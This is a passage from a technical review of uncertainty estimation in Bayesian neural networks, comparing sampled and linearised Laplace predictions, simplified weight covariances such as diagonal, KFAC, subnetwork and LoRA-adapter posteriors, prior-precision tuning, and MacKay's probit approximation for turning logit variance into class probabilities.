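In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which exchanges information between patches, followed by a small fully connected network, or MLP, which processes each patch separately.

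They started from a transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on five other image datasets. They gave a Laplace posterior either to the attention layers or to the MLP layers of the last two blocks, ignored all covariances between weights and drew 50 samples. Accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Attention, sampled | Attention, linearised | MLP, sampled | MLP, linearised |
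|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 87.9% | 85.5% | 87.3% |
| DTD (textures) | 71.5% | 71.8% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| RESISC (aerial images) | 89.2% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet-R (artworks) | 73.1% | 73.9% | 58.9% | 68.7% |

The two predictions differ by less than one percentage point on every dataset when the attention layers are uncertain, but sampling loses up to 9.8 points when the MLP layers in the same blocks are uncertain instead. Both cases use the same pretraining, datasets, number of draws and form of covariance, so none of these is enough to explain why sampling works for attention.

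The location of the uncertain weights does differ. The MLP layers of a standard vision transformer have about twice as many weights as its attention layers, and they apply two uncertain matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The posterior may also be wider in the MLP layers. Li and colleagues did not vary these factors separately. In the earlier tests on convolutional networks, the weights of every layer were uncertain, so errors could build up through the whole network.

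Sampling and linearising can reach similar accuracy but predict different probabilities. With uncertain attention layers on CIFAR-10, the negative log-likelihood was 0.170 for sampling and 0.092 for linearising. On CIFAR-100, sampling scored slightly better, at 0.444 against 0.459.

Another experiment serves as a control by making only the final layer uncertain. The logits are then linear in the uncertain weights, so both predictions should agree apart from sampling error and differences in how the logits become probabilities. On four of the datasets, the two accuracies differed by at most 1.2 points. On DTD, however, sampling scored 2.5% and linearising 68.1%. Curvature cannot cause this gap, so something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in the numerical calculation or the settings. In this experiment, linearising took 5.5 milliseconds per image and sampling took 189.

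Li and colleagues found a larger failure in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, when they made the MLP layers of its last four blocks uncertain. They fine-tuned it on three tasks with two possible answers:

| Task | Sampled | Linearised |
|---|---|---|
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 38.3% | 69.8% |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 50.0% | 61.1% |
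| Recognising paraphrases | 33.5% | 71.0% |

Two of the sampled scores are well below the 50% expected from random guessing. These networks are much larger than those in the 2020 and 2024 tests, though small by current standards, and most of their weights stayed fixed. The results show that sampling can still fail at this size, but they don't show how it behaves when every weight of a large transformer is uncertain.

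### Regression

Li and colleagues also tested 11 regression datasets with small ReLU networks, this time with the full weight covariance and 1,000 draws. Sampling gave a larger root-mean-square error and a worse negative log-likelihood than linearising on all 11. Four of them show the size of the gap:

| Dataset (observations) | Error, sampled | Error, linearised | Negative log-likelihood, sampled | Negative log-likelihood, linearised |
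|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo motors (167) | 1.63 | 0.66 | 3.80 | 1.05 |
| Concrete strength (1,030) | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| Airfoil noise (1,503) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.79 | 0.42 |
| Power plant output (9,568) | 0.36 | 0.22 | 1.35 | −0.06 |

A shortage of draws cannot explain the gap. Li and colleagues used up to 50,000 draws on the power plant data, but the scores levelled off at about 1,000. The larger errors show that sampling shifts the average prediction as well as widening the spread, as the second-order term does in the two-weight network.

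### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation uses the variance to search for the lowest or highest value of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, such as the outcome of an experiment. A model that is easier to evaluate predicts the function with error bars, and a rule picks the next input by balancing inputs with promising predictions against inputs with high uncertainty. The usual model is a Gaussian process with a simple general-purpose kernel.

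Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, replaced the Gaussian process with linearised ReLU networks and started each search from 20 random inputs. Two of their three test problems were standard functions of two variables. The third was to reproduce a particular MNIST digit by choosing the brightness of 784 pixels, using only each attempt's distance from the target. The linearised networks performed at least as well as the Gaussian process on all three problems and better on the harder ones. On the digit problem, they produced close matches within a few steps, while the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search.

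Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this success to the accuracy of the underlying networks. The experiments therefore support the linearised network as a practical model but provide little evidence about the quality of its variance. They also do not include the real networks run with sampled weights, so they cannot show whether linearising helped.

The method can fail when the search range has no limits. Far from the data, the output of a ReLU network changes along a straight line that keeps rising or falling, and the linearised standard deviation also grows in proportion to the distance. A common rule for finding a maximum picks the input with the highest value of

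f(x) + βσ(x)

where σ(x) is the standard deviation and β sets how much uncertainty counts. If the prediction rises by 0.5 per unit of distance, σ by 0.1, and β is 2, the score rises by 0.7 per unit without end. The rule then always proposes a point as far away as the search range allows, however little the data support the trend.

Kristiadi and colleagues suggest bounding the search and spreading the initial inputs evenly within the bounds, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. They also suggest using other activation functions or a rule that stays close to the data. Sampling the real network would not help, because each sampled ReLU network also follows a straight line far from the data.

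### Three explanations for the failure

Researchers have three explanations for why sampled predictions underfit, and each predicts a different condition under which sampling should work:

| Explanation | Sampling should work if |
|---|---|
| Mismatched models | The covariance comes from the real network rather than the linearised one |
| Redundant weights | The network has no null directions |
| A Gaussian that is too wide | The Gaussian covers only weights that fit the data |

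Immer and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between models, since the GGN posterior belongs to the linearised network but the predictions come from the real one. They conclude that the posterior itself is not at fault. But in their own two-weight classifier, removing the mismatch is not enough. With the exact Hessian, the standard deviation of w falls from 0.58 to 0.47, yet 19% of the draws still have a negative slope, and the sampled prediction still underfits. On CIFAR-10, narrowing the GGN posterior raises accuracy from 21.7% to 80.8%, even though the predictions still come from the real network and the mismatch remains. Their argument is a good reason to use the linearised network with a GGN posterior, but it is not an explanation of the failure.

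Roy and colleagues attribute the underfitting from sampling to redundant weights, and Laplace diffusion, which avoids null directions, does restore the accuracy. They also state that sampling underfits only in networks with more weights than the data require. But sampling also underfits in the two-weight classifier, which has six observations and a GGN with eigenvalues of 1.97 and 0.46, so neither direction is null.

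The regression results are less decisive. Although the airfoil network has fewer weights (701) than training observations (about 1,200), sampling increases its error by more than half. Redundancy could still be the cause, because the network's 100 ReLU units contribute null directions.

A Gaussian that is too wide can explain both the two-weight classifier and the narrowed posterior. Variational inference provides further evidence. It fits a Gaussian by minimising the average loss of real networks sampled from it, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Weights that fit badly raise this loss, so minimising it discourages the Gaussian from covering them. The Laplace approximation does not discourage this.

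Li and colleagues applied variational inference to the same MLP layers of the vision transformer, again ignoring covariances. Sampling from the variational posterior gave 89.6% on CIFAR-100 and 73.3% on ImageNet-R, compared with 85.5% and 58.9% for the Laplace posterior. On the regression data, it improved the negative log-likelihood on 10 of the 11 datasets. Both methods were applied to layers with the same redundant weights, so redundancy does not rule out good sampled predictions.

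This comparison has two weaknesses. Variational inference also changes the centre of the Gaussian, so the change in width may not explain all of the improvement. And on three of four sets of small greyscale images, sampling from the variational posterior was less accurate than sampling from the Laplace posterior (62.0% compared with 73.4% on a set of abdominal scans, for example).

The third explanation fits the results best, but "too wide" is imprecise, since the Gaussian in the two-weight classifier has the right standard deviation but is in the wrong place. More generally, sampling fails when the Gaussian gives substantial probability to weights that fit the data badly in the real network. Null directions are a major source of such weights in large networks, and using the GGN instead of the exact Hessian can make the problem worse.

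### Accurate predictions with the wrong variance

Linearising the network almost guarantees that its accuracy is preserved, because the mean output is still the trained network's output. In regression, multiplying Σ by 100 would make every error bar ten times as long but leave the root-mean-square error unchanged. With two classes, the favoured class also stays the same, because the logit's distribution is symmetric around the trained network's value.

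Li and colleagues' method linearises each activation function separately and carries a mean and a variance from layer to layer. Like ordinary linearisation, it has the trained network's output as its mean prediction. In their regression test on crime rates in US communities, the two methods therefore had the same error, 0.703. The negative log-likelihood was 2.66 for their method and 1.28 for ordinary linearisation, entirely because the variances differed.

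A linearised classifier can also be accurate but very underconfident. On the small set of handwritten digits, Immer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 96.4% for the linearised network with two hidden layers, and 97.4% for the trained network alone. But the linearised network's negative log-likelihood was 0.25 instead of 0.09, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 14 percentage points on average, instead of 1.6. Most of that gap must be underconfidence, because at 96.4% accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 3.6 points of it.

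The average gap between confidence and accuracy can also be misleading, because a classifier that is usually wrong can score well if it is nearly always unsure. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 9.5 points for the sampled prediction and 8.4 for the linearised one, although their accuracies were 21.7% and 81.4%.

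## How simplified weight covariances distort output variance

In a linearised network, an error in the weight covariance Σ affects the output variance but not the mean output. The full Σ is too large to store for most networks, so practitioners replace it with a smaller approximation, such as a diagonal, a set of blocks or the covariance of a few selected weights. Each replacement changes the output variance, even if the model is linear in its weights and its posterior is exactly Gaussian.

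### Two correlated weights

Suppose the two weights in the linear model f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 each have posterior variance s², and their correlation is −0.9. At the input (1, 1) the output is w1 + w2, with variance s² + s² − 1.8s² = 0.2s². At (1, −1) the output is w1 − w2, with variance 3.8s².

A common shortcut keeps only the diagonal of the precision matrix Σ⁻¹. The GGN and the prior give this matrix directly, and inverting its diagonal takes one division per weight. In the example, the diagonal entries are 1/(0.19s²), so each weight gets a variance of 0.19s². This is the variance of one weight with the other held fixed, which is much smaller than its overall variance. Both outputs then get a variance of 0.38s², which is almost twice the true value for w1 + w2 and a tenth of the true value for w1 − w2.

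Nine observations at (1, 1), with noise variance 1 and α = 1, produce exactly this posterior, with s² = 0.53. The shortcut therefore overestimates the output variance where the data lie and underestimates it where there are none. The underestimate worsens with more data. After 999 observations at (1, 1), the true variance at (1, −1) is still 2, but the shortcut gives 0.002.

Other simplifications distort the same two outputs differently:

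| What the simplified covariance keeps | Variance of w1 + w2 | Variance of w1 − w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.2s² | 3.8s² |
| Diagonal of the precision matrix | 0.38s² | 0.38s² |
| Diagonal of the covariance matrix | 2s² | 2s² |
| Only w1, with w2 fixed | 0.19s² | 0.19s² |
| Only the direction that the data determine | 0.2s² | 0 |
| Only the direction with the largest variance | 0 | 3.8s² |

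The error near the data grows with the number of weights. If the output is the sum of 100 weights and is again observed nine times, its true variance is 0.11, but the diagonal precision gives 10.

Averaged over the training inputs, the diagonal precision never gives too little variance. With the full covariance, the linearised variances at the training inputs, each divided by the noise variance, add up to MacKay's γ, the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the eigenvalues λ of the GGN. The diagonal precision replaces these eigenvalues with the GGN's diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and λ/(λ + α) is concave in λ, so the replacement cannot decrease the total. In the example, the total rises from 0.95 to 1.8. *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* (2026) proves a related result for variational inference: a covariance made of a diagonal plus a few extra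 directions also overestimates the variance on the training set, unless the true covariance has the same form.

### Diagonal covariances in small classifiers

Immer and colleagues compared full and diagonal covariances on eight small classification datasets, using linearised networks with two hidden layers. The diagonal version had the worse negative log-likelihood on all eight, although on two of them the difference was only 0.01. It never beat the trained network alone. The largest differences were on these four datasets:

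| Dataset | Trained network alone | Full | Diagonal | Full, refitted | Diagonal, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass types | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle outlines | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Satellite images | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Tuning the prior precision separately for each method did not make up for the missing covariances, but refitting the Gaussian within the linearised model did help. The last two columns do this with variational inference, and there the diagonal version nearly catches up or does better. This is probably because the Laplace approximation measures curvature only at the trained weights. If the network classifies an example with near certainty, p(1 − p) is close to zero at those weights, so the example hardly narrows the posterior. Variational inference averages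 this factor over the whole Gaussian, which includes weights that give less certain predictions for the example.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* infers from a comparison by Daxberger and colleagues that the structure of the covariance matters much less than one might expect. In that comparison, diagonal and last-layer covariances often matched or beat more faithful ones. But predictive scores on familiar inputs can miss the error at (1, −1), because few test inputs resemble that point.

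### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Foong, Li and colleagues tested such inputs in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). They studied variational inference with a factorised Gaussian, which treats all weights as independent. If the true posterior is Gaussian, this method gives each weight a variance equal to the reciprocal of its diagonal entry in the posterior precision matrix.

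They first proved a limit on what independent weights can express. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed input weights and independent output weights Wᵢ. If hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, and b is the output bias, the variance is

Var[f(x)] = ∑ᵢ Var[Wᵢ] hᵢ(x)² + Var[b]

Each hᵢ(x)² is zero on one side of a boundary and a parabola on the other, so it is a convex function of x. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex. The variance at any point between two inputs therefore cannot exceed the larger of its values at those inputs. If the variance is low at two clusters of data, it must also be low in the gap between them. The proof requires only that the weights be independent, not that they be Gaussian.

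Correlated weights can avoid this limit. Three ReLU units that switch on at −1, 0 and 1 form a triangular bump if their output weights are 1, −2 and 1. Suppose the weights vary only in this proportion, so that the height of the bump is uncertain with variance v:

| Variance at x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated weights | 0 | v | 0 | 0 |
| Same variances, no correlation | 0 | v | 8v | 26v |

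Without the correlations, the uncertainty in the gap extends to the data at 1 and 2. Variational inference would avoid the resulting misfit by shrinking the variances, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

Foong and colleagues tested the theorem's relevance on noisy sine-wave data in two clusters. When they used a factorised Gaussian over all the weights of a ReLU network, a case the proof does not cover, the output variance was still convex. When they fixed the input weights and used a full covariance for the output weights, the variance rose in the gap between the clusters. The convexity therefore came from treating the weights as independent, not from fixing the earlier layers.

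In a repeat of the experiment with 50 tanh units, the factorised Gaussian gave error bars of similar size in the gap and at the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and linearised Laplace with a full covariance both gave narrow error bars at the data and wider ones in the gap.

For a test on real data, they sorted each regression dataset by one input variable, removed the middle third and used it as the test set. They repeated this for every input variable. On seven of nine datasets, the factorised Gaussian and linearised Laplace performed comparably. The other two concern the energy efficiency of buildings and the condition of a ship's engine. There, the networks with one tanh layer had these negative log-likelihoods:

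| Test set | Trained network alone | Variational, factorised | Variational, full covariance | Linearised Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, random | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Energy, middle third | 105 | 100 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| Ship, random | −5.5 | −5.8 | −3.4 | −6.4 |
| Ship, middle third | 260 | 385 | −2.2 | 15.7 |

On random test sets, the factorised Gaussian does as well as linearised Laplace, or nearly as well. It fails badly on the middle third, and giving the same variational method a full covariance removes most of the failure. The energy scores have large standard errors (59 for the factorised Gaussian), so the ship data are firmer evidence. Foong and colleagues conclude that only linearised Laplace does well on random test sets and avoids catastrophic results on the middle third. But linearised Laplace's score of 15.7 on the ship data is still very poor, and the full-covariance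 variational method did much better there.

### Kronecker factors

A diagonal approximation ignores every covariance, while the Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC) keeps some of those within each layer. The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the weight's input times the output's derivative with respect to the sum that the weight feeds into. The exact curvature of a layer is therefore a sum, over training examples, of Kronecker products of an input matrix and a derivative matrix. KFAC averages the input matrices and the derivative matrices separately, then takes the Kronecker product of the two averages. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, this reduces storage from four terabytes to eight megabytes.

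The product of two averages can be larger or smaller than the average product. Take a single weight with two training examples and noise variance 1. If (a, g) is (2, 0) in one example and (0, 2) in the other, the true curvature is 0, because the weight affects neither output. KFAC multiplies the average a², the average g² and the number of examples, which are all 2, and gets 8. With α = 1, it gives the weight a variance of 0.11 instead of the correct 1. If the examples are (2, 2) and (0, 0) instead, the true curvature is 16 and KFAC again gives 8, so its variance is almost twice the correct value.

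KFAC also drops the covariances between layers. In the two-weight network w1·w2·x, each weight is a separate layer. With the observation y = 1 at x = 1 and noise variance 0.01, adding the prior precision of 1 to the GGN gives a matrix with 100 on the diagonal and 99 off it. Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero nearly doubles the output variance at x = 1, from 0.00995 to 0.0198. In a chain of L such layers, the overestimate approaches a factor of L as the data become more informative.

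Immer and colleagues saw signs of such errors in their image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.4 percentage points for a linearised network with KFAC and 1.7 points for the equivalent Gaussian process. They attribute the better calibration to the full covariance, which the Gaussian process uses implicitly. But the two methods also differed in their data, because the Gaussian process used only 3,200 training images. The Gaussian process was also slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images (0.82 compared with 0.84).

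### Fixing most of the weights

Another way to shrink the covariance is to treat only a subset of the weights as uncertain and fix the rest at their trained values. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that such a subnetwork always underestimates the variance of the full linearised Laplace posterior, and that adding weights to the subset reduces the error. Their theorem concerns an average over inputs in an idealised large-sample setting. A short argument shows that the inequality also holds at every single input. The full linearised variance is the largest value that

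2J(x)δ − δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

can take over all weight changes δ. Fixing some weights restricts δ, and a maximum over fewer choices cannot be larger.

Raha and colleagues propose two rules for choosing k weights. Gradient-Laplace takes the weights with the largest average squared derivatives over a reference dataset. Greedy-Laplace starts with the top 2k weights by the same measure and picks k of them one at a time, updating the precision matrix after each pick to account for correlations. Under strong symmetry assumptions, they prove that Gradient-Laplace is the best possible choice for large datasets, and that an earlier rule, which keeps the weights with the smallest diagonal precision, is the worst.

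"Best" refers to inputs that resemble the training data. Suppose the linear model has nine observations at (1, 0), with noise variance 1 and α = 1. The data constrain w1 but leave w2 at its prior variance of 1. Gradient-Laplace with k = 1 keeps w1, which gives the correct variance of 0.1 at (1, 0) but zero at (0, 1), where the true variance is 1. The earlier rule keeps w2 and is correct only at (0, 1). Gradient-Laplace can compute its derivatives on a different reference dataset, but this helps only if that dataset includes unfamiliar inputs.

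Raha and colleagues compared the standard deviations from each subnetwork with those from the full posterior, for networks with up to 1.7 million weights. They could compute the full posterior's standard deviations because they used only 2,000 training images and worked in function space. On three smaller image classifiers, their rules came about ten times closer to the full posterior than the earlier rule did.

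They also tested whether the variances help a program to explore. In each of 16,000 rounds, the program sees a random point in a disk and picks one of five options. A large reward is available only in a thin outer ring, and only for the option that matches the point's quadrant. The program draws a possible reward for each option from the predictive distribution and picks the highest. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always picking the best option:

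| Uncertain weights, out of 11,001 | Regret, k = 100 | Regret, k = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest diagonal precision | 47,185 | 33,796 |
| Nearest the output | 35,340 | 30,556 |
| Gradient-Laplace | 38,177 | 8,212 |
| Greedy-Laplace | 21,569 | 8,617 |

With no uncertainty, the regret was 43,299. The advantage at k = 500 is clear, but most of the other values have standard errors of 6,000 to 8,000, so the ranking at k = 100 is doubtful.

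### Only the last layer

The most popular subnetwork is the last layer. The network is linear in these weights, and the Jacobian is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, points out that using only this layer ignores uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a training image, both images get the same variance.

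Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* that linearising only the last layer loses little in practice. In their tests on regression, classification and language tasks, last-layer linearisation consistently matched full linearisation and often came close to ensembles, with much less computation.

Their theoretical analysis compares the probability p(D) that each version assigns to the training data, using networks with random weights. Full linearisation has an advantage only when there are far more training examples than units in a layer, and in their experiments this advantage disappeared after training. But p(D) does not measure whether the variance is right at an unfamiliar input.

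These results are compatible with the underestimate that Raha and colleagues proved, because their comparison holds the prior precision fixed, and lowering it can raise the last-layer variance again. Researchers also disagree about older evidence. The survey reports that in tests by Brosse and colleagues (2020), last-layer dropout recovered only part of the benefit of treating the whole network as uncertain, but Wilson and colleagues cite the same work as showing comparable performance.

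### A few directions instead of a few weights

A low-rank covariance keeps a few directions in weight space, each of which can combine many weights. Some methods keep the directions that the data determine most strongly, which removes training-null directions. Faller and Martin (2025) instead choose directions to reproduce the output variance in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*.

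The directions ΣJ(x)ᵀ for a chosen set of inputs reproduce the full variance at those inputs exactly. For a network with one output, a thousand inputs therefore need at most a thousand directions, however many weights the network has. Faller and Martin derive the best directions for any smaller number, and in their experiments, fewer directions than 1% of the number of weights could be enough. Computing the best directions requires the full Σ, so for larger networks they use an approximation, which in many cases did better than selecting individual weights.

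As with subnetworks, restricting the weights to a few directions can only lower the variance. So for a fixed prior precision, the set of directions with the largest total variance is the closest to the full posterior. Faller and Martin use this total to compare methods when the full posterior is unknown. They also report that earlier researchers who used at most ten directions got posteriors so narrow that they had to be widened artificially.

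*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) applies the low-rank form to the weights instead of their covariance. Each weight matrix is W = ABᵀ, where A and B have only a few columns and their entries have independent Gaussian distributions. Weights that share an uncertain factor become correlated. For example, if W₁ = a·b₁ and W₂ = a·b₂, their covariance is the variance of a times the means of b₁ and b₂. In the paper's tests, this method detected unfamiliar inputs substantially better than independent weights did, but ensembles of five networks, with up to 33 times as many parameters, could still have better likelihoods on familiar data.

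### Adapters for language models

Fine-tuning a large language model often changes only a small part of it. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a trainable product BA of rank r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, B and A together have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

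Bayesian versions put a posterior on the adapter alone, but a full covariance for the one adapter above still takes 17 gigabytes at four bytes per number. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the original Laplace method for LoRA, by Yang and colleagues, therefore needs Kronecker factors and then a low-rank approximation of those factors. It also requires backpropagation through the model for every prediction. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reduces the number of uncertain weights to about r² per layer. With r = 8, that is 64 weights, whose full covariance has 4,096 entries.

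The product BA has the same redundancy as the two-weight network, since doubling B and halving A leaves the product unchanged. *BaLoRA* (2026) avoids multiplying uncertain weights together by making only A random. The layer's output is then linear in the uncertain weights and exactly Gaussian for a given input to the layer, although later layers can still distort this distribution.

With B fixed and r = 8, uncertainty in A can move the layer's 4,096 outputs in only eight directions, and the adapter posterior contains no uncertainty about W₀. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, therefore goes too far in describing this posterior as still capturing uncertainty in the full weight space. The posterior describes the uncertainty about the adapter that remains after fine-tuning, which is useful for the fine-tuned task but gives little information about gaps in the original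 training.

Simplifying the covariance between outputs can also make predictions worse. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Yang and colleagues got their most accurate and best-calibrated predictions by sampling with the full covariance instead of a diagonal one.

### Choosing the prior precision

Every covariance structure also depends on the prior precision α. In the example with nine observations at (1, 1), lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance at (1, −1) from 2 to 20, but raises the variance at (1, 1) by only 5%. So α mainly affects the error bars for inputs unlike the training data. A validation set from the same source as the training data is little help in checking them.

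Tuning α cannot fix the diagonal approximation in this example. It gives a variance of 2/(9 + α) at both inputs, which is below 0.23 for every positive α, whereas the true variance at (1, −1) is 2.

A standard way to choose α without a validation set is to maximise the Laplace estimate of p(D). Setting its derivative to zero, with the curvature held fixed, gives

α = γ/‖θ*‖²

The best α therefore depends on the size of the trained weights. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is a problem in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by any positive number k leaves the network's function unchanged. A smaller k always reduces the weight decay penalty, so the loss has no minimum and MAP weights do not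 exist. The k at which training stops depends on settings such as the learning rate and the batch size.

The error bars then depend on these settings too. Suppose a normalised weight and an ordinary weight both have derivative 1 at some input, the data don't constrain either one, and the shared prior precision α is 1. The output variance is then 2. If the normalised weight is ten times larger, its derivative is 0.1 and the output variance drops to 1.01, even though the network computes the same function. Giving the normalised weight its own prior precision of 0.01 restores the variance to 2.

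Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a separate prior precision for each normalised group of weights, which usually means one per layer. They also recommend replacing θ* in the formula for p(D) with the weights that minimise the linearised network's own loss, since training rarely ends at a true minimum. More training did not remove the need for this. These choices change only the variance, which accounts for all the differences in negative log-likelihood:

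| Network and task | Trained weights, one α | Trained weights, α per layer | Linearised optimum, one α | Linearised optimum, α per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, digits as sets of points | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Small residual network, digits | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net, image reconstruction | −1.16 | −1.70 | −1.79 | −2.24 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |

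Using the linearised optimum matters most for the two residual networks, while separate prior precisions hardly affect them. The first three networks were small enough for an exact GGN, but ResNet-50 has 23 million weights and required KFAC.

Dropping the constant term from the linearised model lowered ResNet-50's score further, from 0.190 to 0.112 with one α. This is justified when normalisation covers every layer before the last. But it also improved the score of a ResNet-50 without normalisation layers, where that justification does not apply, from 0.193 to 0.096 with one α per layer.

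## From output variance to class probabilities

In regression, the predictive variance is the linearised variance plus the noise variance. In classification, the linearised variance describes the logits, which a sigmoid or softmax must still turn into probabilities. Daxberger and colleagues point out that the step from outputs to predictions has an exact solution for regression with Gaussian noise but needs a further approximation for classification. That approximation can introduce a larger error than linearising the network does.

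### Logits, probabilities and labels

An uncertain binary classifier has three variances. The logit f has variance v. The probability p = σ(f), where σ is now the sigmoid, has its own variance. The label y, which is 0 or 1, varies even when p is known. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues, 2026) separates the same three levels: the network's latent output, its link to an observation, and the combined prediction.

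Let p̄ be the average of p. Since y² = y, the variance of the label is p̄ − p̄². Subtracting and adding E[p²] splits it in two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first term on the right is aleatoric, the average randomness of a label whose probability is known. The second is epistemic. In regression, the noise variance stays the same when v changes, but here the total depends only on p̄, so for a given p̄ the aleatoric term must change with v. Suppose p is the probability of heads. A fair coin has p = 0.5, while a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails has p = 1 or p = 0. Both give a label variance of 0.25, which is entirely aleatoric for the fair coin and entirely epistemic for the other, where a single toss would reveal p.

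### A logit with mean 5 and variance 25

Suppose a logit is Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 25. At the mean, the sigmoid is 0.993 and its slope, p(1 − p), is only 0.0066, so linearising the sigmoid gives the probability p a variance of 25 × 0.0066², or about 0.0011. Numerical integration over the logit gives a variance of 0.095, 86 times as large, and lowers the mean probability from 0.993 to 0.827. The label variance is then 0.143, of which 0.048 comes from the label's own randomness and 0.095 from uncertainty about p.

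Linearisation fails here because the sigmoid is almost flat at 5 but steep near 0, which is only one standard deviation away. About 16% of the logits are negative and so give the other class the higher probability. At a mean logit of 0, linearisation instead overestimates the variance, as it does for tanh. For the sigmoid it gives 1.56, but the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25.

An interval for the probability can be computed without linearisation, because the sigmoid is increasing and so maps each percentile of the logit to the same percentile of the probability. The central 95% of the logits runs from −4.8 to 14.8, so the central 95% of the probabilities runs from 0.008 to above 0.999. The linearised interval runs from 0.93 to 1.06, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1.

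### MacKay's approximation

MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier should output its average probability over the weight posterior. This "moderation" makes the most probable network's output less extreme. For a logit with mean μ and variance v, the approximation is

E[σ(f)] ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, derive it in three steps:

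1. Replace σ(f) with Φ(λf), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Setting λ² = π/8 gives both curves a slope of 1/4 at zero.
2. Average Φ(λf) over the Gaussian logit. Φ(λf) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z lies below λf. Since Z − λf is also Gaussian, the average is exactly Φ(λμ/√(1 + λ²v)).
3. Replace Φ with the sigmoid again.

In the example, the formula gives 0.821, and the exact value is 0.827. Stopping after the second step gives 0.830, which is closer here, but Mucsányi and colleagues found that the third step generally helps.

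The same formula yields a variance. The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so differentiating the approximation with respect to μ estimates E[p(1 − p)]. Writing q for the approximate mean probability, the identity for the label variance then gives

Var(p) ≈ q(1 − q)(1 − 1/√(1 + πv/8))

This agrees with the second-moment formula that Mucsányi and colleagues use. The table keeps the mean logit at 5 and compares both approximations with numerical integration:

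| Logit variance | Mean of p, exact | Mean of p, MacKay | Variance of p, linearised | Variance of p, exact | Variance of p, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.00004 | 0.00018 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.00018 | 0.0060 | 0.015 |
| 25 | 0.827 | 0.821 | 0.0011 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 0.689 | 0.687 | 0.0044 | 0.180 | 0.181 |

MacKay's formula for the mean probability is off by at most about 0.01. That error can still matter when missing the less likely class has serious consequences. At a logit variance of 4, for example, the formula gives that class a probability of 0.042 instead of 0.032. The variance formula works well when the logit variance is large, but at a logit variance of 1 its result is twelve times too large because it is a small difference between two approximate numbers.

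With two classes, the formula never changes the favoured class, because it divides the mean logit by a positive number.

### Logit variance that changes no probability

With several classes, the softmax divides each exp(f) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Adding the same number to every logit f multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Logit variance that comes from such shared shifts therefore has no effect on the class probabilities.

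Suppose two logits, f₁ and f₂, have means 2 and 0 and each has variance 10. The first class's probability is σ(f₁ − f₂). If the logits are perfectly correlated, their difference has variance 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0, and the probability is 0.88 in every draw. If they are independent, the difference has variance 20, and the average probability is 0.66. Computing the average probability therefore requires the covariance between the logits, which is in the off-diagonal entries of J Σ Jᵀ, as well as the variances on the diagonal.

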